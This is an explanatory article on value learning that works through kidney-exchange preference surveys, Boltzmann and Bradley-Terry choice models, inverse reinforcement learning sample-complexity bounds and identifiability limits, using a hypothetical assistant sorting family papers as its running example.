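# How much observed behaviour justifies high-stakes action on inferred human values

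## Inferring what people value from what they do

Value learning is a branch of artificial intelligence research in which a system infers what people want and acts on the inference. The evidence is mostly behaviour, such as which of two options somebody picks, how they drive or file documents, or when they reach for the off switch. Researchers turned to behaviour because people's aims are hard to write down. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) compared this difficulty to that of recognising a cat in a video, where hardly anybody could write down the criterion but a system can learn it from labelled examples. Mistaking a dog for a cat does little harm, but a system that acts on a mistake about what a person values may do something that nobody can undo. How much evidence a system should have before it acts is still an open question.

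### Learning whom to give a kidney

Patients who need a kidney often know somebody who is willing to donate but medically incompatible. A kidney exchange lets two such patient-donor pairs trade, with each donor giving a kidney to the other pair's patient. The United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands all use algorithms to find these trades, because there are too many combinations for a person to search. Sometimes the algorithm finds two sets of trades that would help the same number of patients but not the same people, so it needs a way to break the tie.

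Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used ordinary people's moral judgements to break ties in kidney allocation. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. First they asked 100 people which patient attributes an allocation policy morally ought to consider, and which it ought not to. On the "ought" side, people named age 80 times, health that depends on behaviour 53 times, general health 44 times and dependents 18 times. (The instructions had mentioned age as an example, which probably raised its count.) The researchers then built eight fictional patients from the top three attributes. Another 289 people each judged all 28 possible pairs, choosing which patient should get a single kidney, which produced 8,092 judgements. The average respondent took seven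 minutes over the whole survey, or at most fifteen seconds a pair.

The researchers used the Bradley-Terry model to compute a score for each profile from these choices. If profile *i* has score *p*ᵢ and profile *j* has score *p*ⱼ, the chance that a respondent picks *i* over *j* is *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ). The table gives these scores next to a second set of weights, which the researchers made up to keep the profiles in the same order but with tiny, equal steps between them.

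| Patient profile | Score from the survey | Same order, equal steps |
|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drinks, otherwise healthy | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30, rarely drinks, skin cancer in remission | 0.236 | 0.999 |
| 30, drinks heavily, otherwise healthy | 0.103 | 0.998 |
| 70, rarely drinks, otherwise healthy | 0.070 | 0.997 |
| 30, drinks heavily, skin cancer in remission | 0.036 | 0.996 |
| 70, rarely drinks, skin cancer in remission | 0.024 | 0.995 |
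| 70, drinks heavily, otherwise healthy | 0.011 | 0.994 |
| 70, drinks heavily, skin cancer in remission | 0.003 | 0.993 |

The algorithm first found the largest possible number of transplants, then used the scores only to choose among the matchings that reached that number. The restriction was sound because, as Freedman and colleagues pointed out, no respondent had faced a choice between, say, two patients of one kind and three of another, so the answers could not justify such a trade. In simulations of five years of daily matching, the ordinary and adapted algorithms both matched about 62% of pairs, but the adapted one matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as patients with the bottom profile. Most of the shift affected pairs who are hard to match anyway, those with a patient of blood type O or a donor of type AB. Using the equally spaced weights instead hardly changed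 the results, so the order of the profiles mattered much more than the exact weights.

That finding holds for breaking ties but shouldn't be carried over to other uses of the same numbers. If an exchange dropped the rule about the number of transplants and simply maximised the total score, the survey scores would lead it to help one patient from the top row (1.000) over four from the second row (4 × 0.236 = 0.944). The equally spaced weights would never lead it to do so, even though the respondents' answers are the same in both cases.

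Freedman and colleagues called the work a proof of concept and did not recommend using the weights in a real exchange. Online workers may not represent the public, and a real process would need patients, donors and surgeons, as well as expert advice on matters such as the outlook for somebody with skin cancer in remission. Pooling the answers also hid disagreement, since some respondents preferred the heavy drinker to the patient most people put first. Freedman's follow-up, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), estimated a spread of preferences from the same answers and sampled from it for each new pair. On a scale where 1 is the most preferred profile and 8 the least, matches had a median average rank of 3.24, against 3.66 with the single set of scores and 4.06 with no priorities at all. This measure favours the new method, because the sampled preferences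 both guide the matches and grade them. A person may also answer the same kidney question differently on another day, as *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) reports.

### Rewards, demonstrations and comparisons

The kidney scores serve as a small reward function, a rule that gives each situation or act a number for how much a person values it. The survey answers were pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two options and picks one. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) describes this as a popular way to elicit moral preferences for AI. A demonstration, by contrast, is a recorded stretch of behaviour, such as a drive across town, in which the person had countless options that nobody listed.

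Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from demonstrated behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and the system finds, by trial and error, behaviour that scores well on it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the IRL problem for "observed, optimal behavior". The assumption of optimality matters because people make mistakes. Later researchers have tried to learn the mistakes along with the values, but *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that several of these attempts still assume that the person's way of choosing stays fixed over time.

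Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the form of value learning that most people have encountered, because it was used to train ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect people's preferences between answers and use them to fit a reward model, a learned stand-in for the reward function. Finally, they train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The standard reward model uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which was also used to rank the kidney patients. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes practice on problems whose answers a computer can check.

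A policy gives the probability of each available act in each situation. Lambert writes *J*(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π and *J*\* for the highest expected total reward that any policy could achieve. The policy's regret is the difference, *J*\* − *J*(π). In value learning, regret is calculated using the person's true reward function. A system has only an estimate of that function, so it cannot calculate its own regret, which may be high even when the system does very well by its estimate.

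### From a choice to a probability

To get from choices to values, a system needs a human model, an assumption about how a person's values produce that person's choices. The usual assumption is that people are Boltzmann-rational: they choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that this one model can cover demonstrations, comparisons, physical corrections to a robot's movement and even the act of switching the robot off. In its simplest form it gives the probability of a choice as

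$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta\, r(c')}}$$

Here *C* is the set of options open to the person, *c* is the option the person picks, and the reward function *r* gives each option its value. The sum in the denominator runs over every option *c*′ in *C* and makes the probabilities add up to one. The number *e* is about 2.718. The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random. If one of two options is better by one unit of reward, a person with β = 1 picks it 73% of the time and a person with β = 3 picks it 95% of the time. As β grows without limit, the probability that the person picks the best option approaches 100%.

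With only two options, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model, and each score *p* equals *e* raised to the power β*r*. The top two kidney scores, 1.000 and 0.236, therefore predict that about 81% of respondents would choose the first patient over the second. Because the scores measure how reliably people choose one patient over another, Freedman and colleagues warned against reading them as proof that saving the first patient is four times as important.

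The formula gives the probability of a choice given a person's values, and a system has to use it to infer the values from the choices. The system starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each candidate reward function before it observes any choices. When the person makes a choice, the system multiplies each prior probability by the probability that the formula assigns to that choice under that reward function, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. The result is the posterior, which becomes the prior for the next choice.

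Each part of the formula can be wrong. A system that sets β too high treats slips as sincere preferences, and *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) finds this error particularly harmful to the inference. The formula also implies that people almost never make mistakes when one option is far better than the other, but tired or distracted people still do. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, however much better one option is. When a system learns from demonstrations, it also has to guess the set *C*, and Jeon and colleagues note that a wrong guess can spoil the inference. For example, a driver who takes the slow road may like the scenery, or may not know that there is a fast one.

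### Enough for a task, or enough to optimise

How much evidence is enough depends on what the system will do with it. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to perform backflips in less than an hour, using 900 comparisons between video clips a second or two long. *What is narrow value learning?* calls work of this sort "narrow", meaning that it aims at the behaviour people want in one domain and does not expect that behaviour to carry over to new circumstances. The essay also classes most research on IRL as narrow. Its companion piece, *What is ambitious value learning?*, describes the much larger aim of learning what humans care about so well that a system optimising for it could do better by people than they could do for themselves. The practical dangers it lists include acting on the learned function before it has settled and meeting situations unlike those in the data.

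Both dangers showed up on a small scale in the 2017 experiments. In one variant, Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the beginning of training and then let the agent optimise. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it kept repeating the same volley. A program compared the clips in these runs using the game's true reward, so human error played no part. The reward function learned from the early comparisons still captured only part of that reward, and the agent optimised that part.

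Soares describes the same gap with more at stake. A set of training examples might rate happy people highly and suffering people poorly, but contain no lifelike dummies that imitate happiness, because nobody thought to include them. A powerful system could then fill the world with dummies. Soares wants the system to notice when its examples don't show whether a feature matters, and to ask its operators. He considers this problem unsolved, since a system may spend weeks asking about wind patterns before asking whether brains matter.

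Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, raises a different objection, which better coverage would not resolve. What people choose, what they intend, what is good for them and what is morally right can all differ, and people can be mistaken about each. Gabriel concludes that inference from human behaviour cannot by itself settle which values a system ought to follow. Somebody still has to decide whose behaviour counts and what it is evidence of.

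### The family papers

In a hypothetical case, a woman is clearing out a house with the help of an AI assistant that handles disposal. Over one week, the assistant sees her throw away five old letters. It then has to decide whether to destroy several remaining boxes of family papers.

It considers two hypotheses, that she values the papers and that she does not, and starts from even odds. If she does not value them, the chance that she discards any given letter is 0.9. If she does, the chance is 0.3, since even people devoted to preserving family history throw some things out. Under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, these figures mean that discarding a letter is better than keeping it by about 2.2 units of reward if she does not value the papers, and worse by about 0.85 if she does.

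Each discard is three times as likely if she is indifferent to the papers (0.9 / 0.3 = 3), so each one triples the odds, provided she decides about each letter separately. The odds are 3 to 1 after one letter, 9 to 1 after two, and 243 to 1 (3⁵) after five. The posterior probability that she does not value the papers is then 243/244, or 99.6%.

The multiplication is correct, but the human model may be wrong. If a woman who treasures the papers would still discard an old letter six times in ten, because most old letters are dull, each discard favours indifference by only 0.9 to 0.6, and five of them bring the odds to about 7.6 to 1. The assistant can't tell from what she did that week whether 0.3 or 0.6 is the better figure. It also doesn't know whether the letters were typical of what is in the boxes. Throwing out five reminders from an insurance company is poor evidence that she would throw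 out a grandfather's diary. The week may not have been typical either, if she was grieving or had to hand over the keys on Friday. And the odds compare two beliefs about her but leave out the assistant's other options, such as putting the boxes in storage until she has had time to look.

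## How many observations are enough when the model of the person is right

If the assistant sorting the family papers had the right figures for how the woman behaves, three discarded letters would make it more than 95% sure that she does not value the papers, and seven would make it more than 99.9% sure. This case is easy because it has only two hypotheses, which predict quite different behaviour. Most inferences about values involve many considerations at once, and the system has to learn how much each matters.

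The sample complexity of a problem is the number of observations a system needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated confidence. Sample complexity results assume that the person chooses in the way the human model describes, and usually that the observations are independent draws from the situations that matter. These assumptions are generous, so the results describe how many observations a system needs under favourable conditions.

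### Matching a person's average behaviour

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how many times a system must observe a person performing a task before it can do about as well. They assume that the person's reward is a weighted sum of *k* known features. For a driver, the features might record whether the car is in the right-hand lane or has just hit another car. The system is given the features but not the weights. It observes *m* trajectories, each a complete run of the task, and calculates how much of each feature the person accumulates on average. Later steps count for less in this calculation, so with a discount factor γ of 0.9, each step counts 90% as much as the one before. The system then looks for a policy with nearly the same averages. Such a policy earns nearly the same reward as the person, whatever the weights are, because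 the reward depends only on the features.

The question is then how quickly an average settles down. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, answers it for independent quantities that lie between 0 and 1. The chance that the average of *m* of them misses the true mean by more than τ is at most

$$2e^{-2\tau^2 m}$$

A feature is never larger than 1, so its discounted total is never larger than 1/(1 − γ), and multiplying by 1 − γ brings it into the required range. With *k* features, the chance that at least one average misses is at most *k* times as large. Abbeel and Ng allow a total error of ε in the reward and reserve half of it for sampling error. They measure that error as the straight-line distance between two lists of *k* averages, which can be √*k* times the largest single miss. Each average must therefore be within ε/(2√*k*) of the truth, which after rescaling means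 τ = (1 − γ)ε/(2√*k*). Setting the chance of failure to δ and solving for *m* gives

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{\left(\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\right)^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

With ten features, a discount of 0.9, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the fraction is 20/0.0001, or 200,000, and the logarithm of 400 is about 5.99, so the formula requires about 1.2 million trajectories. The highest possible total reward in this example is 10, so an error of 0.1 is 1% of the maximum.

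| Change to the example | Trajectories that suffice |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2 million |
| 99.9% confidence instead of 95% | 2.0 million |
| 20 features instead of 10 | 2.7 million |
| Error of 0.05 instead of 0.1 | 4.8 million |
| Error of 1 instead of 0.1 | 12,000 |
| Discount of 0.99 instead of 0.9 | 120 million |

Greater accuracy requires many more trajectories than greater confidence does. Making failure fifty times less likely adds about 65% to the number of trajectories, while halving the error quadruples it. The number in the last row is so large partly because of the units. With a discount of 0.99 the highest total reward is 100, so an error of 0.1 is only 0.1% of the maximum, which is a much stricter requirement. Holding the error at 1% of the maximum brings the number back to 1.2 million, although each trajectory then has to run about ten times as long.

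Abbeel and Ng needed far fewer trajectories in their own experiments. One used a simulated grid of 128 by 128 squares with 64 features. The formula requires about 10 million trajectories for an error of 1% of the maximum, but the system came close to the expert's performance after only a few. In a driving simulator, one of the two researchers demonstrated five styles for two minutes each, including one that hit as many cars as possible, and the system recognisably reproduced all five. They could not measure regret in the driving experiment because nobody had specified a true reward, and they picked the final policies by inspection.

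The formula requires so many trajectories because it has to cover the most erratic person the assumptions allow, one whose totals swing between zero and the maximum from one run to the next. People doing a familiar task vary much less. If the standard deviation is a tenth of that worst case, roughly a hundredth as many trajectories are enough. The method of proof also inflates the number. Abbeel and Ng assume that the sizes of the weights add up to no more than one, and under that assumption a system that controlled the largest single miss, instead of the straight-line distance, would need only about 120,000 trajectories for the same guarantee. So 1.2 million trajectories are certainly enough, but fewer may be too. The theorem gives no guarantee for a system that has watched only fifty runs, but it doesn't show that fifty is too few.

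### Learning the reward itself

A system that matches a person's averages can act in that person's place in the same surroundings, and Abbeel and Ng point out that it may do so without recovering the reward function. But *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) shows that a learned reward is guaranteed to carry over to surroundings where actions have different effects only if the system knows the true reward up to an added constant.

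Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied problems with a finite number of states *S* and actions *A*. They give the system the person's best action in every state for free, and the samples serve only to show how the world responds to each action. The number of samples that suffices to find a reward under which those actions really are best grows as

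$$\frac{S^2}{g^2}\,\ln(SA)$$

Here *g* is the smallest margin by which the person's action beats an alternative in any state. As *g* approaches zero, the number of observations grows without limit, because a tiny error in the system's model of the world can then change which action looks better.

*A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2021) constructs families of problems on which every method fails at least half the time unless the number of samples grows at least as fast as *S* ln *S*. Its simulations used seven states, seven actions and a margin of about 0.0032. For a problem of that size, about 370 samples are too few under the 2021 formula, while the 2019 formula guarantees 95% confidence only with about 1.4 billion, even if every state is equally easy to reach. Every method tested succeeded less than half the time near or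 below the lower figure and improved only well above it. The range between the two figures is too wide to be much help in deciding whether a system has seen enough to act.

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, closed most of this gap for a different target. Many rewards fit any given behaviour, so they ask how many samples a system needs to estimate the whole set of rewards that fit. They prove that every method needs a number of the order of

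$$\frac{H^3 S A}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta}+S\right)$$

and that simply sampling all states and actions equally often gets by with that number, apart from logarithmic factors. *H* is the number of steps in the task and ε is the largest error allowed in the reward of any action. The formula leaves out a constant factor, so it shows how the requirement grows but does not give a count. Doubling the number of steps multiplies the requirement by eight. Halving the error multiplies it by four, and so, very nearly, does doubling the number of states once there are many of them. With 100 states, raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% adds only about 4%.

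The number of observations needed grows with the number of states, and this is the most serious obstacle outside the laboratory. Ten yes-or-no facts about a situation give 1,024 possible states, and twenty give more than a million. Practical methods therefore describe situations by a few features and assume that the reward depends only on those. Metelli and colleagues also let the system put the person in any state and observe what that person does, whereas a system that observes ordinary life sees only the states that arise.

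Simplifying assumptions can also make the inferred reward less stable. Metelli and colleagues give an example in which the reward depends only on the state a person ends up in, and an action leads to the better of two states with probability close to one half. A very small error in that probability can reverse which state the person seems to want.

### Learning from comparisons

Pairwise comparisons avoid part of this difficulty, since the system does not have to learn how the world responds to each action. Suppose a person picks the better of two options with probability ½ + *h*. By a one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the majority of *m* independent choices points the wrong way is at most

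$$e^{-2h^2 m}$$

For 95% confidence, *m* has to be about 1.5/*h*². The kidney scores predict that 81% of respondents prefer the first profile to the second, and 16 choices are enough to establish that order. The third and fourth profiles are the closest neighbours in the ranking, at about 60% to 40%, and ordering them takes about 165 choices. A preference of 51% to 49% would take about 15,000. The survey's 289 choices on every pair are more than enough to settle how the group ranks any one pair of neighbours.

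With many options, a system fits a single set of scores to all the comparisons at once. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the amount of data it needs depends on two quantities. One is the margin, the difference between two options' true scores. The system ranks a pair correctly as long as its error is smaller than the margin. The other is connectivity, which measures how well the comparisons link the options to one another. If people compare films with films and books with books but never a film with a book, the system can't rank the films against the books, however many comparisons people make. *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) uses the same two quantities to analyse datasets in which one answer in each pair is the best of several.

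More data can reduce error surprisingly slowly. Pukdee and colleagues ran a simulation with 16 items in which the Bradley-Terry model was exactly right. Increasing the number of comparisons about a thousandfold, from 128 to 131,072, reduced the typical error in the learned scores by about 60%, from 0.24 to 0.10 on a scale from −1 to 1.

They also trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four real datasets and tested them all on the same questions, using another reward model's outputs as the correct answers. Comparisons from the same source as the test questions gave 82.2% accuracy. HH-RLHF, a dataset in which many comparisons concern safety, gave 74.0%. A third dataset, SHP, had smaller margins than HH-RLHF but much better connectivity to the test questions, and gave 78.4%. Accuracy differed even though the number of comparisons was the same, so that number alone is a poor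 guide to how much a system has learned.

Each answer may also carry very little information. If someone picks the option they prefer 51% of the time, each choice is almost as unpredictable as a coin toss, but it gives only about 0.0003 bits of information about which option they prefer. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) extends this to people who answer after gathering only limited information. Their answers can vary a great deal and still reveal almost nothing about what they would want on reflection. The paper proves lower bounds on the number of comparisons needed, which hold for every learning method, including those that choose each question based on earlier answers.

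A system also needs some limit on the reward functions it considers. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies a system that sees batches of answers with the acceptable ones marked, then has to pick an acceptable answer from a new batch. The paper considers sets of answer pairs where every way of calling one answer in each pair good and the other bad matches some candidate reward function. If there is a limit to how many pairs such a set can contain, a finite sample is enough. Without a limit, the candidates are so flexible that past verdicts never constrain new ones enough, and no finite sample can guarantee success.

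The number of examples needed grows slowly with the number of candidate reward functions, provided the true reward is among them. Hanneke and colleagues cite an earlier result for systems that learn from examples of good answers, in which the shortfall after *m* examples is of the order of ln *N*/*m*, where *N* is the number of candidates. Going from a million candidates to a million million therefore only doubles the number of examples needed for the same shortfall.

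### Getting more from each observation

A person who sets out to teach can convey a lot with a few examples. The system can infer from each demonstrated action that it was at least as good as the alternatives, which rules out some combinations of weights. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrote an algorithm that repeatedly picks the demonstration that eliminates the most remaining combinations. They tested it on 20 random grids of 9 by 9 squares with eight features. On average, 17 demonstrated actions were enough for a learner to choose correctly in 99.3% of squares.

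The algorithm can pick so well because it already knows the reward the learner is trying to find. A human teacher may know it too, at least roughly. Brown and Niekum built a second learner that assumes the person is teaching. It draws conclusions from what the person leaves out, since a good teacher would have included an example of anything important. In a ball-sorting task with well-chosen demonstrations, it learned faster than a standard method. The same assumption would mislead a system that watches people who aren't teaching, such as the woman clearing out the house, who did not pick five letters to show the assistant her limits.

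When nobody is teaching, the system can choose its own questions. Brown and Niekum compared several ways of doing this on 100 random grids. Asking about the square where the right action was most uncertain ended up no better than asking at random. Asking where a mistake might cause the largest loss came close to the benchmark set by the teaching algorithm. A robot could use the same estimate of possible loss to judge when it has seen enough. This is encouraging for a system that may have to take high-stakes actions, because the questions that protect against large losses were also efficient. *Optimal Top-$k$ Identification from Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) considers a system that chooses its comparisons one at a time to find the best few items on a list, and gives a lower bound on the expected number of comparisons that depends on how close the items are.

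Watching without asking can also be efficient if the person faces hard decisions. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, take the example of an emergency doctor who has to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The best rule is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack reaches some threshold *c*. The threshold reflects the doctor's values: at *c* = 0.1, missing a heart attack is nine times as bad as treating somebody who isn't having one. To locate *c* to within ε, it is enough to observe

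$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\varepsilon}$$

decisions, where *p*꜀ measures how common cases near the threshold are. If patients' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then *p*꜀ = 1, and 74 decisions locate the threshold to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are a hundred times rarer, it takes about 7,400. If every diagnosis is certain, no number of decisions will do, because every doctor treats a certain heart attack and sends a healthy patient home. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can improve on the formula by more than a constant factor.

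The low numbers hold only if the doctor always applies the threshold correctly and the observer knows the probability in each case. If the observer doesn't know which pieces of information the doctor uses, the number of observations needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. Laidlaw and Russell also assume that people minimise their expected losses, and acknowledge that this is not always true.

It takes many choices to establish which of two nearly equal options is better, but close calls help the system learn how much better one option is than the other, even when the person sometimes slips. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a choice that could go either way gives about 25 times as much information about the size of the difference as one that the person makes 99% of the time. The assistant would learn almost nothing about how the woman weighs family history against an empty house from a hundred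 discarded insurance reminders, and might learn more from one hesitation over a damp photograph album.

### Situations too rare to appear in the sample

A system that has acted many times without complaint still has only limited evidence about what would draw a complaint. Suppose a person objects to a fraction *p* of the system's acts, independently from one act to the next. The chance of seeing no objection in *n* acts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that leaves at least a 5% chance of this silence solves

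$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the 95% upper bound on how often the person would object is *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 100 documents have been discarded without an objection, the bound is about 3%. If the boxes hold another 2,000 documents of the same kind, the woman might want to keep as many as 60 of them. The approximation is poor after five letters, but the exact equation gives a bound of 45%. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million acts without an objection.

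The careful driver in Abbeel and Ng's simulator had no collisions in two minutes. By the same calculation, that record alone cannot rule out an average of one collision every 40 seconds. The policy the system learned from this driver did have some collisions, though very few.

Guarantees about average reward also do not rule out rare disasters. In the example with 1.2 million trajectories, a policy passes if its expected reward is within 0.1 of the person's. Suppose the person always earns the maximum of 10. A policy that earns 10 in 99 runs out of 100 and 0 in the other averages 9.9, so it passes.

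The 3/*n* rule also applies separately to each kind of situation. A system that has acted 1,000 times in ordinary situations without an objection can put the overall objection rate below 0.3%. If none of those acts took place in an emergency, *n* for emergencies is zero, and the person might object to everything the system would do in one.

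## What more observations of the same kind cannot settle

A system that has never seen an emergency can learn something from the next one, but some other gaps remain however much it observes. Sometimes several reward functions predict exactly the same behaviour, so even unlimited observations of that behaviour cannot favour one over the others. This is called a failure of identifiability. The system's model of how people choose may also be wrong, which is called misspecification. More data can then make the system more confident without making it more accurate.

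### Different values, identical behaviour

Suppose the woman clearing out the house has kept the family papers in her cellar for years. She may value owning them, or she may get nothing from owning them but would feel terrible about destroying them. The table expresses each explanation as a reward function, with points for each year and a yearly discount factor of 0.9.

| | She values owning the papers | She would hate to destroy them |
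|---|---|---|
| Keeps the papers this year | 1 | 0 |
| Destroys the papers this year | 1 | −9 |
| Lives a year without them | 0 | 0 |
| Total if she always keeps them | 10 | 0 |
| Total if she destroys them now | 1 | −9 |

Keeping the papers scores 9 points higher in both columns. The Boltzmann formula depends only on this difference, so both reward functions predict the same choice with the same probability every year, and a century of records would not distinguish between them.

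The difference matters if the cellar is about to flood. If she values owning the papers, saving them is worth 9 points to her (ten points' worth of future years, discounted by one year), and the assistant should move the boxes upstairs if she would lose fewer than 9 points by it. If she would only hate to destroy the papers herself, she loses nothing in the flood, and the assistant should leave the boxes in the cellar.

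Researchers call the step from one column to the other potential shaping. Take any function Φ, the potential, that gives each state *s* a number, and change the reward for taking action *a* in that state to

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]$$

Here *s*′ is the next state, and 𝔼 averages over the states the action might lead to. In the table, Φ is −10 while the papers exist and 0 once they are gone. After discounting, whatever shaping subtracts at one step is added back at the next, so the total changes only by the potential of the starting state, which the person cannot affect.

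Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that shaping leaves a Boltzmann-rational person's behaviour unchanged. Shaping adds the same amount, Φ(*s*), to the long-run value of every action open in state *s*, so the probability of choosing each action stays the same. Kang also states the converse, which Magnac and Thesmar proved in econometrics in 2002. If two reward functions produce the same behaviour in a given environment, they can differ only by shaping. Richer data from that environment can therefore narrow the candidates to reward functions that differ only by shaping, but no further.

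Economists often get round this by fixing the reward for one "anchor" action in each state. In a well-known model of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine, whose cost the researcher specifies in advance. Behaviour then determines the rest of the reward function. Kang calls this a normalisation and points out that it does not limit which preferences the model can represent. It can still change what a system does in a new environment. In the example, setting the reward for leaving things alone to zero selects the right-hand column, and the assistant lets the papers rot. Assuming that reward depends only on the person's state, not their actions, selects the left-hand column instead. The woman's behaviour over all those years does not show which assumption is right.

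### Telling values from mistakes

Shaping is a problem even if the system knows how well the person chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider the case where it does not. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and blunders. An observer sees only the policy π and has to infer a pair (*p*, *R*) for which *p*(*R*) = π.

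Every reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the observed policy π, because a planner can ignore the reward function. Without further assumptions, behaviour therefore rules out no values. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier result on corrupted rewards to show that, whatever policy the system adopts, some reward function that the behaviour cannot exclude gives that policy at least half the worst possible regret.

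Scientists face a similar problem when they fit a curve to data. Infinitely many curves pass through the same points, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference does not help here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. Several absurd explanations of a person's behaviour have short programs.

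| Reward function | Planner | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for everything | Produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward | She wants nothing |
| 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | She wants exactly what she does, every time |
| −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | She always does what she least wants |
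| Her true reward function with the sign reversed | Her true planner, but with the sign of its input reversed | She wants the opposite of what she pursues |

The top three explanations take only a little more code than the policy itself. Any explanation that fits the behaviour also yields the policy when its planner is run on its reward function, so none can be much shorter than these three. The bottom one is the true explanation with two minus signs added, so it is about as simple as the true one.

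Armstrong and Mindermann expect a sensible explanation to be considerably longer, because it would have to include how strong each bias is and why. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Participants asked about a famous puzzle involving gambles differed over the rational answer, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A sensible explanation therefore contains information about whoever is judging, which behaviour alone does not supply.

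This last step is a conjecture, and the case against simplicity depends heavily on it. The proofs show that the absurd explanations are at most a fixed amount longer than the shortest one, but not that the sensible explanation is longer than they are. Simplicity priors usually halve a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit of program, so if an absurd explanation were only ten bits longer than the sensible one, it would start out about a thousand times less likely. The lengths also depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, a term with no agreed definition, and acknowledge that their result fails in some contrived languages.

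The argument also assumes, in the observer's favour, that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. More data, even from new situations, would therefore not help.

Evidence about how a person reaches a decision might help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob has both of the remaining tens, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. In this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites. An observer who could inspect her reasoning might see whether she was relying on the cards or on Bob's manner, but would first have to know which parts of her brain represent each.

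People often agree when they infer one another's values and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which values are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. Boltzmann rationality is a strong normative assumption, but weaker ones can also rule out some interpretations. For example, assuming that people get what they want more often than they get the opposite rules out that the woman secretly wants the reverse of everything she pursues. It does not rule out that she wants to do exactly what she does, slips included. Taking her word for what she values is also an assumption, because what a person says is behaviour too.

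### A human model that is nearly right

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies how close to the truth a system's human model has to be. It separates this question from identifiability by assuming that the right human model would lead to the right reward function. The paper measures a human model's error by its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the person's real behaviour, which is zero when the predicted and actual choice probabilities agree and grows as they move apart.

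Their first result applies when actions vary continuously. For any dataset and any human model, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs arbitrarily little from the model but whose true reward function is very far from the inferred one, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. The recorded actions are even the ones this person favours most.

Hong and colleagues illustrate the result with a choice of any number between 0 and 1, such as a dial setting. A person prefers either low or high settings, and the only recorded choice is at the very top. Under a Boltzmann model, this choice implies that the person likes high settings. The person actually likes low settings, but has a fixation on a tiny range that includes the recorded choice, which makes settings in that range about a billion times more attractive than they should be. If the range is much narrower than a billionth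 of the dial, the person's overall behaviour barely differs from what the model predicts, yet the inferred preference is the opposite of the real one.

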